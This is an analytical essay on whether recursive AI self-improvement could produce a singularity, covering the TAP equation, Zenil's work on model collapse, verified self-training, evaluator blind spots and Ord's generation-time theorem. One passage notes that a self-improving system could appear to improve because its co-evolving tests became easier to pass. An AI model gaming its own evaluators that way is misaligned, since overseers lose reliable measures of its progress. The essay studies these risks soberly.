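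Simon (2023), discussing the first edition of Landgrebe and Smith, describes seven features that make a system fully complex in their sense. One is chaos, in which small differences at the start lead to large differences later. Another is drivenness, in which a reliable supply of energy keeps the system from settling into equilibrium. A third is context-dependence, as when the boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps changing. On Simon's reading, Landgrebe and Smith think that human-level AI would require an adequate overall model of some fully complex system, either the brain or something in its environment, and that no such model is possible.

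William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, argues in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) that they show only a practical impossibility with current mathematical techniques. Smith came close to this position when the book appeared. In University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), he said that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus. He clearly did not expect one, but future mathematics is future knowledge, and if Popper is right, nobody can know that such a revolution won't happen.

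A more basic problem is that the objection assumes engineers must model a mind to build one. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* begins its summary of the argument with this assumption, that building human-level AI requires emulating in software the kind of system that produces human-level intelligence. But evolution produced human brains without modelling anything. Longo and his colleagues even conclude from the history of life that extraordinary complexity can arise without a law that entails it. Training a neural network is a little like evolution, since engineers repeatedly adjust the network to improve its results and do not specify in advance how it will handle every case.

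Landgrebe and Smith could answer that a machine must still cope with complex systems around it, such as human societies, that it cannot model fully. But people cannot model these systems fully either, so a machine needs only an equally good partial model to match them. The argument is more useful as a caution about the limits of a superintelligence, since even a much more intelligent machine may be unable to predict a chaotic system far ahead.

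### An equation for combining things

Although Kauffman denies that any law entails the evolution of life, he also helped to create an equation for how quickly possibilities multiply. The two positions are compatible because the equation counts new things and does not identify them. It is known as the TAP equation, after the Theory of the Adjacent Possible, and Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, write it essentially as follows:

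Mₜ₊₁ = (1 − μ)Mₜ + Σ αᵢC(Mₜ, i)

Mₜ is the number of things that exist at step t, such as molecules, species or inventions. The constant μ is the share of them that disappears at each step, through extinction or obsolescence. C(Mₜ, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from Mₜ, and αᵢ is the share of those combinations that produce something new. Σ means the sum of the results for combinations of every size.

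Growth can be extremely fast because the number of combinations rises much faster than the number of things. Ten things can form 1,023 combinations, counting each thing on its own as one, and twenty can form more than a million.

Most combinations of inventions are useless, and large ones are harder to make work. Suppose that a share α of the attempts to modify a single thing succeed, α² of the attempts to combine two things, α³ of the attempts to combine three, and so on. The sum then simplifies, and each step adds (1 + α)^M − 1 new things. Here is the result for α = 0.1:

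| Things that exist | Things added in the next step | Growth in that step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 16% |
| 20 | 5.7 | 29% |
| 50 | 116 | 233% |
| 100 | about 13,800 | about 13,800% |

If we start with 10 things and none of them disappear, there are about 20 after four steps, 67 after seven and 666 after eight. After nine steps, there are more than 10^27.

Cortês and colleagues find this pattern of a long plateau followed by a sudden explosion in most versions of the equation. In one version, combinations of every size are equally likely to succeed and the process starts with two things. The explosion comes after 85 steps if one in 100 combinations succeeds, and after 7,800 steps if one in 10,000 does. Making large combinations harder also lengthens the plateau without preventing the explosion.

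Extinction delays the explosion but does not prevent it unless the rate is high enough to eliminate everything. In the 85-step case, the total eventually falls to zero if more than 0.5 per cent of things disappear at each step. At 0.4999 per cent, the explosion still happens, but at step 686. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, studied a version with random events. Cortês and her colleagues report that near the threshold, chance can determine whether the total explodes or falls to zero.

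### Does the equation reach infinity?

As written, the TAP equation has no singularity in the strict sense, because each step adds only a finite number of things. Cortês and her colleagues regard this as an artefact of using separate steps, and say that any continuous version reaches infinity in finite time. *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work To Construct Their Expanding Phase Space?* (2022) reports the same result. If the example with α = 0.1 ran continuously from 10 things, it would reach infinity after about 5.1 units of time.

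Later work mostly still finds explosive growth. *Reaction Diffusion TAP* (2023) lets innovations spread through space and finds that growth remains explosive, although innovation can die out in some places. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) derives a formula for the date of the singularity in a simple continuous version of the model, in which each extra item at the start halves the time until the singularity. It also mentions research in which ageing effects prevent a singularity in some cases.

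Under that formula, the process adds only one more thing each time the remaining wait halves. If it starts with 10 things, it has only about 20 when 99.9 per cent of the wait is over. Nearly all the growth would have to happen in a final period too short for anyone to make or test anything. The version with separate steps avoids this problem, but it would require inventors to produce more than 10^27 things in a single step.

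Both versions leave out the work of trying the combinations. If inventors can test only a fixed number at each step, and a fixed share of those succeed, the number of inventions grows linearly however many combinations are possible. Cortês and colleagues suggest a version in which the number of inventors limits invention, but leave it for future research. This limit matters for the singularity debate because a huge supply of possible inventions does not produce an explosion without a rapidly growing supply of researchers, which AI might provide.

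The historical evidence for the equation is also thin. *Is There a 4th Law* claims that it roughly fits the growing complexity of molecules, species and human tools, but many equations produce a curve that stays nearly flat for a long time and then rises steeply. Kremer's model also explains the acceleration of economic history and has separate evidence behind it. Counting inventions is also a poor measure of progress, because a new design of spinning top counts as much as a vaccine.

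The TAP equation is therefore weak evidence that a singularity will happen. It is more useful as a reply to critics who think that unforeseeable inventions rule one out. A model can leave every invention unspecified and still produce explosive growth, just as the urban scaling model gives the pace at which cities need innovations without predicting what they will be.

### Why confident denial fails too

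Cortês and her colleagues also studied a version that combines slow and fast routes to innovation. Modifying single things produces growth of 1 per cent per step, while only one combination in a million succeeds. Growth is almost perfectly exponential for about 200 steps. At around step 210, with only about 17 things in existence, combinations become the main source of growth and the total explodes. Cortês and her colleagues say that the exponential phase gives essentially no warning of the explosion.

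Someone who had only the first 200 steps of data might confidently predict steady growth for ever. A prediction of an explosion at step 210 might be right, but the fitted curve would give no reason to choose that step. Cortês and her colleagues could estimate the timing because they knew the mechanism and its constants. In the real world nobody knows all the relevant constants, and a new invention may change them.

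If people cannot foresee discoveries that would speed up AI, they also cannot foresee all the discoveries that would remove the obstacles critics point to. Modis, for example, did not foresee the cheap smartphones that upset his internet forecast. Kurzweil's dates for the singularity rely just as heavily on inventions nobody has made yet. A claim that AI will never match people needs stronger support than the difficulty of predicting progress, such as a proof covering every possible method or a physical limit low enough to prevent it.

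Our inability to predict future inventions is a reason to consider a wide range of outcomes, but it doesn't make a singularity as likely as not, because other evidence may still make some outcomes much more likely than others. It also isn't a sign that a singularity is near, even though Vinge defined the singularity as a limit to prediction. If Popper was right, people in every century have faced such a limit, including centuries in which technology hardly changed.

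## The objection that a model trained on its own output does not improve

The earlier objections could apply to many fast-growing technologies, but this one is specific to generative AI. A language model can write almost unlimited text and code, and engineers can train its successor on the results. That looks like an easy way to start Good's loop, in which machines design better machines, but critics argue that the successor has nothing new to learn because all of its training material came from its predecessor.

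In *On Solomonoff Induction in Large Language Models and the Limits of Self-Improving* (2026), Zenil, who works on algorithmic information theory at King's College London, argues that a company could train each model on the previous model's output and get no improvement. His reason is that improvement requires some way to tell a better model from one that is only different. He does not say that AI can never improve itself.

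### Copying has no direction

Language models learn by predicting the next word in a text. For each word, training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Let Q be the distribution of the source that produced the text, and R the distribution of the model in training. The average penalty, or cross-entropy, is:

H(Q, R) = H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

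H(Q) is the unpredictability of the source, which the model in training cannot change. D(Q‖R) measures how much R differs from Q, and is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The model therefore does best by copying its source exactly. Training on human writing makes it better at producing what people write, but training on the previous model's output does not improve it.

Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia outputs Canberra 70 per cent of the time and Sydney 30 per cent. A successor trained on those answers has an average penalty of 0.88 bits if it keeps the same proportions, and 1.10 bits if it outputs Canberra 90 per cent of the time. Training would therefore push the more accurate successor back to 70 per cent.

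If a model usually names Canberra as Australia's capital, engineers could train its successor on only the most common answer, and the successor would say Canberra every time. But if the model usually said Sydney, the same rule would make its successor wrong every time. A change from the predecessor therefore counts as an improvement only by some standard other than imitation.

A limited number of samples makes things worse. Zenil measures diversity, V, as the chance that two random outputs differ. Suppose each generation sees N outputs from the last and reproduces the proportions it sees. Random variation in the sample makes some outputs more common and others less so, and on average diversity shrinks:

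V after one generation = (1 − 1/N) × V before

With N = 100, about 37 per cent of the diversity is left after 100 generations. Rare outputs disappear first. An output with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of being absent from a sample of 100, and once absent, it cannot reappear in later generations.

If N stays fixed, the model eventually always gives the same output. The probability that a given output is the one that survives equals its original share. Endless self-training in the Australian example would therefore have a 70 per cent chance of producing a model that always says Canberra and a 30 per cent chance of producing one that always says Sydney.

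However, the loss depends heavily on N. With a million samples per generation, losing the same share of diversity takes a million generations. If each generation uses twice as many samples as the last, starting from 100, the total loss over endless generations is only about 2 per cent. Zenil acknowledges that real neural networks add kinds of error that his equations leave out, so the formula cannot predict how fast a language model would deteriorate.

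### Model collapse and how to avoid it

Shumailov and colleagues made the problem famous in 2024 with experiments that trained each new model on the output of the previous one. Successive models lost the rarer parts of the original data, an effect researchers call model collapse. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, consider it a serious obstacle to self-improvement. They cite another 2024 result, by Dohmatob and colleagues, that even a tiny fraction of synthetic data can keep models from improving as their training sets grow.

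However, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that models avoid collapse if developers keep the original real data and add each generation's output to the pool, whereas replacing the old data leads to collapse. For example, suppose the pool starts with 100 real samples, and each generation adds 100 samples drawn from the current pool. Each new batch is a smaller share of the pool, so its random errors matter less. The pool loses about 0.6 per cent of its diversity in total over endless generations, compared with 63 per cent after only 100 generations of replacement.

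Keeping the old data protects what a model has already learned but doesn't teach it anything new. The major AI companies do routinely train small, cheap models on data from their largest ones, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, but this lets a weaker model catch up with a stronger one, which is much easier than producing a stronger one.

Models can also choose training data instead of writing it. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes FineWeb-Edu, a 2024 project that used a language model's ratings to build a filter for educational web pages. In that project, Penedo and colleagues used the filter to cut about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to 1.3 trillion. Training on the filtered text raised scores by 12 per cent on one standard test and 24 per cent on another, compared with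 training on the unfiltered text. One model's ratings improved another model, though the knowledge came from the web pages.

### How little outside correction is enough

If collapse comes from cutting models off from outside data, we might expect developers to need a fixed minimum share of such data in every generation. Zenil shows that they don't. Let P be a fixed, accurate reference distribution, and let αₜ be the share of training data that comes from P at step t:

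Qₜ₊₁ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ

Subtracting P from both sides shows that each generation multiplies the model's error by 1 − αₜ. The outside share can shrink towards zero and still remove all of the initial error in the long run, provided that the shares add up to infinity. Here are two schedules, counting from t = 0:

| Generation | Outside share, 1/(t+2) | Error left | Outside share, 1/(t+2)² | Error left |
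|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50% | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 9th | 10% | 10% | 1% | 55% |
| 99th | 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 50.5% |
| 999th | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 50.05% |

The shares 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up to infinity, so the error eventually disappears. If the shares are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, they add up to only about 0.64, and half the initial error is never corrected.

The table assumes that each model reproduces its training mixture perfectly. With finite samples, Zenil also requires the number of outside samples to keep growing. In his example, generation t uses (t+2)² samples in total. By the 99th generation, the total is 10,000, and the number of outside samples has risen from 2 to 100 while their share has fallen from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. A company's models will therefore not necessarily collapse just because its synthetic data are growing faster than its real data.

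This result does not show whether a model can surpass the reference. The model ends up at P, so if P is human writing, the best possible outcome is a model that writes exactly as people do.

### What Zenil withdrew

Zenil made much stronger claims in the first version of the paper. He called the idea that AI could improve itself indefinitely from its own outputs "mathematically unsound" under current training methods, and predicted an "implosion" of diversity instead of an intelligence explosion. The revised version corrects two of the original arguments.

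One was that the outside share has to stay above a fixed minimum. The first version argued that as the share approaches zero, nothing pulls the model back towards P, so it drifts at random. But the pull can weaken steadily without disappearing, and the schedule 1/(t+2) is a counterexample.

The other concerned the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing data cannot add information about the outside world. If a blurred photograph is equally consistent with several number plates, no software can determine which is the right one. The first version claimed that a learner could escape this limit by preferring explanations in the form of short computer programs. The revised version accepts that the limit has no exceptions, but argues that it matters less in practice because a learner with limited computing power rarely extracts everything its data contain.

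Zenil illustrates this with a small experiment in which more computation extracted more from the same data. He held 16 observed symbols fixed and searched through longer and longer programs that could have produced them. At the largest search, giving every compatible program an equal vote predicted the next 64 symbols with 75 per cent accuracy, while giving shorter programs more weight reduced accuracy to 65 per cent. A small neural network trained on the same 16 symbols managed 54 per cent. The task suited program search, since the true rules were among the candidates.

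This change helps people who expect a singularity, because a closed system that cannot learn new facts about the world may still discover a great deal by working out the consequences of the facts it has. The rules of chess, for example, fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, yet people have studied the game for centuries without working out all of those moves.

Zenil still claims in his subtitle that the singularity is not near "without symbolic model synthesis". By symbolic model synthesis he means building explicit hypotheses, such as programs, equations or causal models, and testing what follows from them. A neural network that does this meets his condition, so the condition excludes much less than the subtitle suggests. He gives no probability or date for a singularity.

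### Whether language models find the rules behind their data

A model could also get more from its data by working out the rule that produced them. Zenil's example is the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The program "print the even numbers" also gives 10 and 12, which are not in the data. If a model reliably found such rules, it could write some training examples for its successor that contain correct information missing from its own training data.

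In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal way to predict the next symbol in a sequence. His method combines the predictions of every program whose output begins with the symbols seen so far. A program of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves its weight. Computers can approximate this calculation but cannot carry it out in full. In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025), Wan and Mei argue that language models already approximate it as a result of ordinary next-word training.

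To test this, Zenil used a set of 177,591 programs, which is small enough for a computer to calculate the vote exactly. Each program prints an endless sequence of the digits 0, 1 and 2. Some repeat a block of up to five digits, and others calculate each digit from the previous one or two. A program that prints the same digit for ever takes 3.58 bits to specify and the most complicated programs take 20.43, so the simplest get about 117,000 times as much weight as the most complicated.

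For comparison he used the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) code, a simple method that predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. If a weighted vote gives KT a tenth of the total weight, the vote always gives a sequence at least a tenth of the probability that KT gives it. Each bit is a factor of two, so the vote can never do more than 3.32 bits worse than KT on any sequence. Zenil's reference system did as much as 3.316 bits worse.

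He then had 26 versions of language models predict the sequences, with their answers restricted to the three digits. The models came from five families and had between 0.8 and 35 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. After 24 digits, every model was more than 3.32 bits behind KT on its worst sequence. The best model was 4.5 bits behind, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. A model that is 36.5 bits behind gives the actual sequence about 100 billion times less probability than KT does.

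Zenil followed some of the models to 256 digits to see whether the gap would settle. In the three closest to the limit, it settled at about 7 to 13 bits, as we would expect from a weighted vote that gave KT less than a tenth of the weight. In three others, it kept growing. He also tested whether any weighting of his programs could explain the models' predictions, and rejected this in 80 of 91 cases. The other 11 were too noisy to decide.

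This is good evidence against the claim that next-word training automatically produces anything close to Solomonoff's method, but weaker evidence about how well language models infer rules in general. The limit of 3.32 bits comes from giving KT a tenth of the weight. Strings of bare digits are unusual material for a language model, and the test leaves out any probability a model assigns to other text, which for one model was up to 83 per cent. In one family, larger models seemed to weight programs in a way closer to Solomonoff's method, but much of that trend disappeared when Zenil put spaces between the digits.

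Other training data may give better results. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya and colleagues trained neural networks on sequences generated by computer programs. Larger networks learned more general ways of predicting, and large networks transferred what they learned to other tasks. Self-improvement also may not need near-ideal prediction, since human scientists have made progress without it.

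### Checking answers from outside

AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that MIRI cited against Chollet, surpassed human players by playing against itself, so a model trained on its own output can improve. But it learned from the results of its games rather than simply imitating its own moves. The rules of Go determined who won, and the program could not change them.

Zenil's first version treated such cases as a narrow exception, because open-ended fields such as language and physical reality have no perfect judge. The revised version gives them much more weight, and distinguishes working without people from working without outside evidence. An AI that ran its own experiments might need no human help and still find out when it was wrong. Yang and colleagues similarly define self-improvement as a process that must run without continuous human supervision but can use outside verifiers.

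Mathematics and programming suit this approach because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in one attempt out of ten. It makes 1,000 attempts, a checker keeps the correct ones, about 100, and the successor trains only on those. The successor still copies its predecessor's output, but only the correct solutions, so it should solve such problems more often. The method needs some initial success, because if every attempt fails, the successor has nothing to train on.

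Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, presented in *Nature* in 2025, does this in mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and learns from the proofs that pass. It solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five contestants solved, but people had to translate the problems into Lean first.

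In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had a language model invent its own programming tasks, and they ran the code to determine the right answers. The model got better at both programming and mathematics without any tasks written by people, although it started as an ordinary language model trained on human text. This is a clear counterexample to the objection in its simplest form.

Some systems also change the software they run on. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the code that organises its work and relies on outside tests to measure progress. Zhang and colleagues see this reliance as a limitation, while Zenil's account treats it as what makes improvement possible. Both are right, because outside tests can show that a new version is better, but only at what they measure.

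Zhang and colleagues propose a further requirement, based on von Neumann's work on self-reproducing machines. Von Neumann thought a machine below a critical level of complexity could build only machines simpler than itself, while above that level the process could become "explosive". Zhang and colleagues suggest AI faces a similar threshold. To keep improving without outside help, a system would need a sufficiently complete description of itself to simulate and modify, and they see no evidence that current language models have one. They offer this as a hypothesis, and the requirement may be too strict. Human engineers build better language models without completely understanding existing ones, and an AI could work on its successor the same way.

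Zenil compared closed and open loops. A program had to identify each of 48 hidden rules from the first eight symbols of the rule's output, and received one more symbol in each of 14 rounds. In the closed loop, the program supplied the extra symbol from its own best guess. In one open loop, it received the true symbol at a random position, and in the other, at the position where its candidate rules disagreed most.

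| Source of each new symbol | Accuracy on the next 64 symbols | Rules identified | Average rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program's own guess | 54% | 1 of 48 | 14.7 |
| True symbol, random position | 99% | 42 of 48 | 7.3 |
| True symbol, most informative position | 100% | 48 of 48 | 5.0 |

(The averages count a rule that the program never identified as taking 15 rounds.) In all three loops, the program's current theory agreed with all the evidence it had accepted, so the program could not have detected its failure by checking the theory against that evidence. The closed loop's poor result is unsurprising because it received no new facts, while the others received 14. Of those two, the loop in which the program chose its questions well needed about 30 per cent fewer rounds. This suggests one way for improvement to build on itself, since a better system could choose more informative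 experiments and so learn faster.

### Where a test is slow or scarce

Verified training works best where a computer can run millions of tests at low cost. Much of AI research can't be tested this way. The publication Transformer lists skills the research requires, such as designing experiments, judging which research is worth doing, managing very large computing clusters and making chips. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance centre GovAI, argues that the data for learning many of these skills do not exist yet, because they depend on experts' unwritten knowledge or on studies that nobody has run.

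Reed considers what would happen if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, described their work aloud and answered an AI's questions. He thinks developers would need months of recordings to begin, their first attempt to use the recordings would fail, and learning to use this new kind of data would take longer still. Many such delays could extend an AI takeoff by several years. Synthetic data may not help much, because a model that does not understand a messy real situation cannot write accurate examples of it.

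Davidson, who expects AI to be able to restart accelerating growth, is more optimistic. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, with far less data than the self-driving car company Waymo needed, so learning from little data is possible. He thinks automated researchers would probably soon work out how. If AI could then learn law, games and drug discovery quickly in digital environments, it might need only a small amount of real experience to learn physical work. He also expects money to overcome much of the data shortage. AI companies' spending on outside data has already risen to billions of dollars a year.

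The example of the teenager shows that efficient learning is possible, but not that AI researchers would discover the method quickly. A teenager also starts with years of experience moving through the world. And money cannot immediately produce more experts. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds simulated tasks for training AI. Some of these tasks teach models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the text they read. Designing them takes people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and he says there are only so many to hire. He warns that a company that tries to expand too fast will "just produce slop".

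Zenil's schedules let the share of outside data shrink, but in his example with finite samples, the number of outside samples still has to grow. This limits how much the schedules help when each sample is a drug trial or a year of running a company, because collecting more takes time, however much text the model can write.

### Evaluators that have to improve

Where outside tests are scarce, developers can train another model to judge the answers. How well this works depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes. Suppose a model is right 1 per cent of the time, and each successor reproduces only the answers that the judge accepted. The judge accepts every correct answer but also 5 per cent of the wrong ones. A wrong answer that is accepted once will probably be rejected later if the judge's mistakes are random, but it will be accepted every time if the judge always makes the same mistakes.

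| Rounds of training | Correct answers, random mistakes | Correct answers, blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 80% | 17% |
| 3 | 99% | 17% |

After the first round, the judge with the blind spot approves every answer the model gives, although 83 per cent of them are wrong.

A judge is especially likely to overlook mistakes that it would make itself. In his tests of language models, Zenil compared the parts of their predictions that no weighting of his programs could explain. These parts correlated at 0.47 between models from the same family and 0.29 between models from different families. He chose this comparison after seeing an earlier result, so the evidence is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to use one model to judge another from the same family. Zhang and colleagues also cite work from 2024 in which language models often did worse after revising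 their own reasoning without outside feedback. Newer models may be better at finding their own errors.

A judge that is good enough for today's models will not stay good enough if those models keep improving. Yang and colleagues note that fixed tests soon become outdated and that human evaluation cannot keep up, so they want automated evaluation to develop along with the model. But a system could then seem to improve because its tests had become easier to pass. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2026 system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, that tries to manage this risk by developing agents and their evaluators together in separate periods, which keeps the standard from shifting too quickly. They find that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own ability to improve.

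Human scientists revise their instruments and standards as they learn, but their experiments can still fail. Zenil wants self-improving AI to face a similar check, so that a system can change its evaluators but something outside its control can still show that the change was a mistake. In mathematics, a proof checker can provide part of this check, but it cannot establish whether a theorem is worth proving or whether its formal statement matches the original question. The only reliable way to test a judgement about which research to pursue may be to do the research and look at the results.

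## What runaway growth requires: the duration of each improvement cycle

An AI system that learns from experiments has to wait for the results, but the growth law dA/dt = kA^p doesn't include any delay. Ord found that when each improvement cycle takes time, growth is usually faster than exponential but doesn't reach a singularity.

### How a continuous loop reaches infinity

Ord starts with a more general law, dA/dt = f(A), in which f can be any rule that links the level of A to its speed of growth. When A grows at speed f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ gives the date of the singularity:

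t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

A reaches infinity at time t* if and only if the total time is finite and f stays above zero, since A would stop growing if f reached zero. For f = A² and a starting value of 1, the total time is 1. For f = A, which gives exponential growth, the total time grows as the logarithm of A and has no upper limit.

Moravec looked for the border between these two cases. In 1999 he admitted that the rule linking computing power V to knowledge W in his model, V = e^W, was "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. The model still produced a singularity when he weakened the rule to V = W², which would hold if knowledge improved each computer and also increased the number of computers, but not when he weakened it to V = W. Any exponent above 1 in the growth law gives a singularity, but it can be distant. In Moravec's 2003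 version, which starts from 1, the singularity comes at time 10 for an exponent of 1.1 and at time 100 for an exponent of 1.01.

For A to grow faster than an exponential without a singularity, its growth rate must therefore increase faster than A but eventually more slowly than every higher power of A. One such rate is A log A. The integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which rises very slowly but has no limit. Here is how long A takes to reach various levels under four growth laws, all starting at A = 10 with the same initial growth rate and using logarithms to base 10.

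| Level reached | f = A | f = A log A | f = A(log A)² | f = A²/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^2 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.15 | 0.9 |
| 10^10 | 20.7 | 5.3 | 2.07 | just under 1 |
| 10^100 | 228 | 10.6 | 2.28 | just under 1 |
| 10^1000 | 2,300 | 15.9 | 2.30 | just under 1 |
| Infinity | never | never | 2.30 | 1 |

If A grows at a rate of A log A, with the logarithm in base 10, the number of zeros in A rises tenfold every 5.3 units of time. This growth is double-exponential, but A remains finite at all times. If the logarithm is squared, A becomes infinite in a finite time, which is a singularity.

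Ord suggests that A log A might arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one contributes in proportion to the logarithm of their total number, because researchers benefit a little from each other's work. But he concedes that the zone between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow, and that ideas getting slightly harder to find could easily push growth out of it. Super-exponential growth without a singularity is therefore a rare special case in continuous models.

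### Steps of fixed length

Feedback loops in the real world move in steps. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the volume rises about every tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone. The steps in AI development are much longer, because engineers have to design, train and test a model before it can help to build the next one. Ord calls the time for one pass round the loop the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations and epidemics.

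If each improvement cycle takes a fixed time, A stays finite after any number of cycles, even when the continuous version of the same law makes it infinite in a finite time. Suppose each cycle takes one year and adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A is 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and about 10 trillion in the following years. Under the continuous version, dA/dt = A², A becomes infinite at the end of the first year, when the stepped version has only reached 2.

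If every improvement cycle takes a year, only a finite number of cycles finish before any given date. Each one adds a finite amount, so the total gain by that date is finite, however large the individual gains are.

Growth is still fast, and after ten cycles A has 209 digits. The doubling time also keeps falling, averaging about 17 days in the sixth year, 8 in the seventh and 4 in the eighth. No singularity will ever come, because every cycle still takes a year, but a forecaster who tracked only doubling times would see them approaching zero and might conclude that one was close.

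### Ord's theorem

A strict singularity is possible if the cycles get shorter. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the durations of successive cycles. Ord proves that A reaches infinity in finite time if, and only if, two things are true:

1. The durations add up to a finite total.
2. The gains in A add up to infinity.

Without the first condition, only a finite number of cycles finish before any date, so A is still finite then. Without the second, A never passes a certain ceiling, however many cycles it goes through. If both conditions hold and the durations add up to four years, A exceeds every finite level within four years. This is because the gains add up to infinity, so a finite number of cycles will carry A past any given level, and those cycles will finish before the four years are over.

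The condition on gains is easy to meet. Walsh's halving gains do not meet it, but gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on do, as does the nearly straight-line growth that Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy considered. Even these modest gains would produce a strict singularity if the cycles shortened quickly enough.

The condition on durations is much harder to meet, because their total must stay finite, and shrinking towards zero doesn't guarantee that. Suppose the first cycle takes two years and computers of the nth generation do the work n times as fast. The cycles then take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on. A million of them take about 29 years, and the total grows without limit. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, infinitely many cycles fit into about 3.3 years. This is Moravec's border between V = W and V = W² in another form.

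Meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee rapid growth. Ord gives an example in which the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds 1/n to A. The singularity comes after about 101 years. Halfway there, the system has gone through about 10^30 cycles, but A has risen by only about 70. In the earlier example with yearly cycles, A passes 10 trillion in six years but never reaches a singularity. Whether growth leads to a singularity in the strict sense is therefore a poor guide to whether people could keep up with it.

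### A floor under the doublings

Ord illustrates the theorem with a simplified version of the doubling model in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). The researchers in the model are AIs running on the computers they improve, so each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last: two years, one year, six months, three months and so on. The durations add up to four years and the number of doublings has no limit, so both conditions hold.

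Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because someone has to manufacture and install the new computers. The first five doublings are unaffected, since the fifth takes a month and a half. The sixth would have taken about three weeks, but it and every later doubling now take a month.

| Time | Speed with no floor | Speed with a floor of one month |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
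| 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 |
| 3.75 years | 16 | 16 |
| 4 years | infinite | 64 |
| 5 years | no value | 262,144 |
| 6 years | no value | about 1 billion |

With the floor, growth is exponential rather than a singularity, though speed still rises about 4,000-fold a year. The length of the floor matters far more than whether there is one. With a floor of one year, computers would be only eight times faster after four years, and their speed would then double every year, about the pace Kurzweil thought computing had already reached in 2001. A floor of one second would also rule out a strict singularity, but speed would have risen 67 million-fold about two seconds before the end of the fourth year and would then double every second.

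In Solomonoff's own model, the cost of computing halves every four years when only people do the research, and money spent on AI adds to the research community. If a year's spending at the starting price could buy AI equal to the whole human computer science community, the model reaches infinity in under five years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth a little over 21. Solomonoff warned that such infinities usually mean the equations are breaking down. In the 11-year case, he thought the research community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold.

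### How low the floor could be

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero, and gives rough figures for three kinds of improvement loop. Designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, takes decades. Designing a better version of pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large dataset, takes months. An AI system can redesign its scaffold, the software that organises its work, in seconds.

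The scaffold loop looks like the best candidate for runaway growth, but it improves only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. If the model inside the scaffold stays the same, the gains will probably run out quickly, and the loop will not meet the condition on gains. Chip development is too slow to meet the condition on durations.

AI could shorten the slower loops, for example by speeding up training so that each new model takes less time than the last. Suppose the first cycle takes 13 weeks and each later one takes 10 per cent less time. With no minimum cycle length, infinitely many cycles would fit into 130 weeks. With a minimum of one week, the first 25 cycles would take about 121 weeks, and new models would then arrive weekly. Ord expects training times to reach a minimum like this, though he doesn't estimate it.

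Whether an improvement cycle has a minimum duration depends on which parts of the loop get faster. In his 2008 essay *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagined chip engineers who are software running on the chips they design. Given chips from six doublings in the future, they would work 64 times as fast. He guessed that human engineers at Intel, given computers from ten years ahead, would shorten an 18-month doubling by about a month. At 64 times the speed, the software engineers would get through a ten-year stall in chip design in less than two months of ordinary time. This is a good answer to Modis's expectation of long lulls between growth curves, but only if everything that held up progress had sped up too.

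This is a demanding requirement. Yudkowsky had to assume that robots and sensors would improve as fast as the chips, and he said the scenario was not "the tiniest bit realistic". If a factory takes a year to build however fast its designers think, each improvement cycle takes at least a year. To allow for this, he suggested that forecasters use the rate at which sensors and robots improve whenever those are the bottleneck.

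### From human speed to a plateau

If generation time has a floor and capability has a ceiling, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to pass through several phases. Growth is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, generation time falls and the growth rate rises, so growth is super-exponential. Once generation time reaches its floor, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than at the start. Finally, capability approaches its ceiling and levels off, as on an S-curve.

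Suppose each cycle raises capability by half. With one cycle a year, capability grows by 50 per cent a year. If AI gradually shortens the cycle to a month, the growth rate rises to about 130-fold a year. If the cycle then gets no shorter, the growth rate stops rising, even though each cycle still raises capability by half.

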